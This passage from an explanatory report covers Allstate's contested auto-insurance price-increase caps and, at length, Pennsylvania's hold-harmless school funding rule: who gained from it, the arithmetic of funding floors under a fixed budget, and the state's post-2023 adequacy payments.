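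The case ended in a $25 million settlement, which a federal court approved in May 2024, according to *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024) by Tycko & Zavareei, one of the customers' law firms. The firm says the settlement covers more than 1.2 million policyholders. That averages no more than about $21 each, before any legal fees.

In 2015 Texas's Office of Public Insurance Counsel, which represents consumers, told Allstate that its method broke state law. According to The Markup's *Texas Drivers Sue Allstate over Secret “Suckers List”*, the office said that an insurer introduces an intent to discriminate if, for example, it limits price rises to 25% for older drivers and 40% for young ones.

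Customers sued in April 2020, soon after the Maryland analysis appeared. Shannon, Palacios and Corbello's *Class Action Complaint* (2020) alleges that Allstate set prices according to how large an increase each customer would tolerate. It also alleges that the company kept many existing customers in older subsidiaries that were closed to new customers, while new customers paid less for similar cover in other subsidiaries. According to the complaint, some households could have saved more than $1,000 every six months by switching. If this is true, those customers' prices did not move even gradually toward the new ones, which applied only to other people. Allstate said that the complaint had no merit.

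A federal judge ruled for Allstate in September 2024 (Law360, *Allstate Freed From Texas Auto Insurance Class Action*, 2024), and the Fifth Circuit upheld that decision on March 10, 2026. Its opinion, *Shannon v. Allstate* (2026), relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which bars customers from suing to challenge prices that a company has filed with its regulator. Allstate had filed its multipliers with the Texas Department of Insurance, which had not disapproved them, so the judges did not decide whether the prices were fair.

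## Pennsylvania's school funding: no district gets less than before

Pennsylvania's school funding rule is a law rather than a learned policy, but it is a long-running example of a relative floor. In 1992 the state promised that no school district would get less state money than the year before, which is a floor with a tolerance of zero. Decades of records show who gained from the rule, and recent budgets show how much it costs to narrow a funding gap without giving any district less.

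### How the rule works

The state's largest payment to its 500 school districts is called basic education funding. Districts also raise money from local property taxes, and the state payment is supposed to help those that cannot raise enough. Until 1992, the state used a formula that counted each district's students and their needs. *Hold “Harmless”* (Loeb and Cooper, 2020) describes how the state replaced this formula with the "hold harmless" rule, under which no district gets less than before. Loeb and Cooper wrote it for Public Citizens for Children and Youth, a Philadelphia-area advocacy group that wants the state to spend more on schools.

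The promise covers a district's total funding, not the amount per student. Suppose a district gets $3 million for 1,000 students, or $3,000 each. If enrollment grows to 1,500 and the total stays the same, the state has kept its promise, but the district gets only $2,000 per student. If enrollment falls to 750, it gets $4,000 per student.

The floor also does not rise with prices. With inflation of 3% a year, a fixed sum loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years, so a tolerance of zero in dollars can still allow a large real loss. The state usually paid more than the minimum. Under the law for 1996–97 (*24 Pa. Stat. § 25-2502.33*), each district received the previous year's amount, and some also received a supplement. According to Loeb and Cooper, the state increased the total every year and divided the increase roughly in proportion to what each district already had.

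In 2016 the legislature adopted a new formula based on need. It counts a district's current students, gives extra weight to those who live in poverty or are learning English, and adjusts the result for local incomes and taxes. But the state applied it only to money added after 2014–15. Each district's payment for that year became a fixed base, which the district would keep no matter how many students it lost.

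The formula therefore distributed only 7.6% of the money in 2017–18, according to *How to Reform Without Reforming* (Kelly, 2022), and 11% in 2019–20, according to *The $1 billion plan to close the gap* (Fernandez, 2021). The Basic Education Funding Commission, which reviews the formula for the state, puts the share at 25.3% in 2023–24 in its *Report and Recommendations* (2024).

### Who gained

The table gives Loeb and Cooper's comparison of districts that have lost students since 1991–92 with districts that have gained them.

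| | Shrinking districts | Growing districts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of districts | 313 | 185 |
| Change in number of students | −167,000 | +204,000 |
| Share of the state's students | About one-third | About two-thirds |
| Share of basic education funding | 47% | 53% |
| Rise in funding per student since 1993–94 | $3,215 | About $1,000 |
| Share of the state's Black and Hispanic students | 18% | 82% |

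The $1,000 rise roughly matched inflation, so the growing districts had about as much per student in real terms as in 1993–94. Funding per student in the shrinking districts rose by 142%. Loeb and Cooper calculate that these districts were receiving $590 million for students they no longer taught.

These averages do not show whether the shrinking districts needed more money. To examine this, Kelly compared what each district received in 2016–17 with what it would have received if the state had used the new formula for all the money. Because of the fixed base, 149 districts received a combined $1.1 billion less than they would have under the formula. Those districts taught 51% of the state's students but 79% of its Black and Hispanic students.

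Kelly then compared these districts with ones that gained from the fixed base, giving more weight to gaining districts that resembled the losing ones. After this adjustment, the two groups matched on every factor in the formula, including poverty, local income, property wealth and tax effort. The share of Black and Hispanic students was still 18.5 percentage points higher in the losing districts, so differences in need, as the state measures it, do not explain the racial pattern. The losing districts also spent $908 less per student. Their state revenue was only about $240 lower per student, so the spending gap probably has other causes too.

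The same kind of floor can work differently elsewhere, depending on which places lose students. From 2021 to 2023, New York City protected schools from mid-year budget cuts when enrolment fell short of projections. *Hold Harmless for Whom?* (Rothbart, Cervantes and Schwartz, 2026) found that schools with more white students were no more likely to receive this protection. Schools with more Black students received slightly more money per student, because their enrolment had fallen further.

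The protection preserved teaching posts, but attendance improved only in 2023, when the city announced the money early enough for principals to plan. The city paid for the protection mainly with federal pandemic relief and still gave extra money to schools that enrolled more students than projected.

### What a floor does to a fixed budget

Without outside money, a state can give one district more only by giving another less. Video uploads don't have this tradeoff, because one user's upload can become more reliable without making anyone else's less reliable. The tests on simulated school funding also avoided it, because they let total spending rise.

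Let B be the whole budget, b a district's old amount and x its new amount. Each of the other districts can lose at most a fraction α of what it had, and together they had B − b. The district's gain is therefore limited:

> x − b ≤ α × (B − b)

If the tolerance is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so no district can gain anything and the rule allows only the old division of the money.

Suppose two districts have the same number of students with the same needs, and one receives 120 and the other 80. With α = 0.05, the richer district can lose at most 6, so the poorer one can reach at most 86, which shrinks the gap from 40 to 28. To give both districts 100, the state would have to take 20 from the richer one, which requires a tolerance of 16.7%.

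The state could instead leave the richer district at 120 and find 40 of new money for the poorer one. If the richer district has u and the poorer one v, the new money needed for equality is:

> (u − v) − 2αu

This is 40 with a tolerance of zero and 28 with α = 0.05. Even a small tolerance saves a lot, because every dollar the richer district loses lowers the target by a dollar and also pays for part of the poorer district's increase.

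How the state divides the new money matters as much as the amount. The next table shows three ways to divide 40 when neither district may lose funding.

| Division of the new money | Richer district | Poorer district | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to what they already have | 144 | 96 | 48 |
| Equally, because their needs are equal | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| All to the poorer district | 120 | 120 | 0 |

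Pennsylvania mostly used the first method until 2015, and from 2016 its formula worked like the second. Dividing new money by need stops the gap from growing, but it does not make up for the unequal base. The state's figures fit this account. Kelly found that the base cost the losing districts $1.1 billion in 2016–17. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *East vs. West* gives the same figure for 2023, although the formula's share of the money had more than tripled by then.

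### Why the state kept the floor

Defenders of the rule say it kept poor rural districts running. WHYY's *How 25 years of changing enrollment has created winners and losers* quotes Dave Reed, then the state House majority leader, whose own district benefited from the rule, as saying that many such districts "would cease to exist" without it.

WHYY compares two districts in 2016–17. Port Allegany, in the rural north, had 880 students, 30% fewer than in 1991, and a median household income of about $37,600. It received about $8,200 per student, and sending all the money through the formula would have cut this to about $4,780. Its superintendent said that local taxes would basically have to triple to replace the loss. South Fayette, a suburb of Pittsburgh with a median income of $80,804, had more than doubled its enrolment. Its funding would have risen from about $1,100 per student to more than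 $1,900.

The formula would therefore have moved money from some poor districts to some rich ones. It would also have given Reading, a city with a median income below $27,000, almost $5,700 more per student. Most of the 63 districts with median incomes under $40,000 would have lost money. Loeb and Cooper oppose abolishing the floor for this reason, although they blame it for much of the inequality. By their count, a quarter of the shrinking districts have poverty rates of at least 20%, and these districts would have lost $332 million.

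A district's costs also do not fall in proportion to its enrolment. A school that loses two students from each class still needs as many teachers and as much heating. Joe Pittman, the state Senate's majority leader, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a district's needs don't automatically decline when its student numbers do. Shrinking districts are also losing local taxpayers.

Another reason, according to the Basic Education Funding Commission, is that the formula relies on unstable data. In one rural district, Forest Area, the estimated share of children in deep poverty rose from 17% to 50% in a single year. Between 2022–23 and 2023–24, the share of the formula money fell for 190 districts. If the total had not grown, they would have lost $48 million between them. The commission recommended averaging the data over three years, but even then 67 districts' shares would have changed by more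 than 10%.

These are good arguments for protecting poor districts and avoiding sudden cuts, but the rule protects every district, however rich, and has no end date. WHYY identified 20 districts that had lost at least a quarter of their students and whose residents had above-average incomes but spent a below-average share of their income on property taxes. The state could have limited the floor to poor districts, or let it fall gradually.

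Marguerite Roza and Hannah Jarmolowski recommend in Education Next's *When it Comes to School Funds, Hold-Harmless Provisions Aren’t “Harmless”* that states adopting hold-harmless rules set an expiry date, because the rules are hard to remove later. David Mosenkis of POWER, a faith-based advocacy group in Philadelphia, told WHYY that the harm rural districts feared should be weighed against the harm underfunded city districts had already suffered for decades.

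In 2021 Governor Tom Wolf proposed protecting both by sending all the state's existing basic education funding through the formula and spending another $1.15 billion so that no district lost money. In the two-district example, this would raise the poorer district to 100 and keep the richer one at 120, which would cost 20 and halve the gap. Wolf wanted to pay for the plan by raising the state income tax from 3.07% to 4.49%. Fernandez reports that leading Republican legislators agreed that more money should go through the formula but opposed the tax increase, and the floor stayed in place.

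### The 2023 ruling and the new money

In February 2023 the Commonwealth Court ruled that Pennsylvania's school funding violated the state constitution, because students in districts with low incomes and property values did not have the same opportunities as others. The ruling covered the whole funding system, including its heavy reliance on local taxes, and left the remedy to the legislature and governor.

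The commission kept the floor and proposed adding what is in effect an absolute floor:

1. It identified districts that met the state's standards for graduation and test results.
2. It found that their median spending was $13,704 per student, after counting students with greater needs as more than one.
3. It multiplied this amount by every district's weighted number of students to get an *adequacy target*.
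4. It subtracted what the district already spent. Any shortfall is the district's *adequacy gap*.

By this method, 387 districts fell short by a total of $5.4 billion. The calculation counts local spending, so a district can meet its target by taxing its residents heavily. East Stroudsburg had no gap, but it would have had a $56.6 million gap if its tax effort had been at the state's 66th percentile. The commission therefore proposed separate payments to districts with very high taxes.

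In 2024 the legislature adopted a similar method and calculated a gap of $4.8 billion. The next table shows the budgets since then, using figures from *Analyzing Year 2 of the K-12 school spending ‘reboot’* (2025) and *Pennsylvania’s school funding debate continues* (2026), both by the Allegheny Institute, a research group that campaigns for taxpayers.

| Budget year | Basic education funding | Part sent through the formula | New money for adequacy gaps and high-tax districts | Yearly total of that money |
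|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $8.16 billion | $225 million | $526 million | $526 million |
| 2025–26 | $8.26 billion | $325 million | $565 million | $1.09 billion |
| 2026–27 | $8.32 billion | $375 million | $565 million | $1.66 billion |

The share of basic education funding sent through the formula fell from about a quarter in 2023–24 to less than 3% the next year, because the legislature raised each district's base to its full payment for 2023–24. With a tolerance of zero, resetting the baseline can only raise the floor, whereas repeated resets could steadily lower the floor for video uploads. Districts that had gained from the formula keep those gains permanently. But a district whose enrolment starts to grow now faces much the same problem as growing districts did in 1992, since over 95% of basic education funding no longer responds to student numbers.

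The legislature also paid $60 million to 182 districts that the fixed base had left with less than their formula share. The law (FindLaw, 2025) divides this sum in proportion to each district's shortfall and makes it part of the base in later years. The payment covers roughly 5% of the total shortfall of about $1.1 billion.

The adequacy money is much larger and, like the third method in the two-district example, goes mainly to districts with gaps. In 2025–26 the Sto-Rox district near Pittsburgh received $1,056 per student in adequacy and tax payments, while the Pittsburgh district received $2. That year the legislature also guaranteed every district at least $50,000, even those without a gap, but this cost only $6.4 million.

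After three budgets, the new money covers at most about a third of the $4.8 billion gap, because some of it goes to high-tax districts and minimum payments. At $565 million a year, closing the rest would take about six more budgets, or nine in all, compared with the seven the commission recommended.

*Closing the Gap* (Suarez, Romberger and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from individual districts. Current and former educators wrote it for Teach Plus, which campaigns for the funding to continue. Wyoming Valley West, a district with about 5,000 students, had a gap of $42 million and received just over $9 million in the first two years. It uses part of the money to pay 16 kindergarten teachers. The small California Area district received about $700,000 towards a gap of more than $3 million, and reduced its kindergarten classes from 25 students per teacher to 17.

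Some of the new money only covers rising costs. Districts planned to spend about 10% of the second year's adequacy money on higher charter school tuition. The commission had recommended adding at least $200 million a year to basic education funding to keep up with costs, but the 2026–27 budget added only $58 million, or 0.7%. Lawyers from the funding lawsuit warn in the Public Interest Law Center's *Law Centers Applaud FY 2026-27 Budget, Caution About Warning Signs Ahead* (2026) that some underfunded districts will have to use adequacy money to meet these costs instead of expanding what they offer. The $4.8 billion figure also dates from 2024, so the true gap may have shrunk by less than the payments suggest.

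It is too early to tell whether the money has narrowed gaps in learning. Suarez and colleagues report better attendance and other early improvements, but they rely largely on interviews with school leaders and have no comparison group. The Allegheny Institute points out that only 44.3% of 11th-grade students were proficient in algebra in 2025, but districts received the first payments only during that school year. The commission advised against judging the reform by five years of test scores and thought assessing its effects would take a generation of students.
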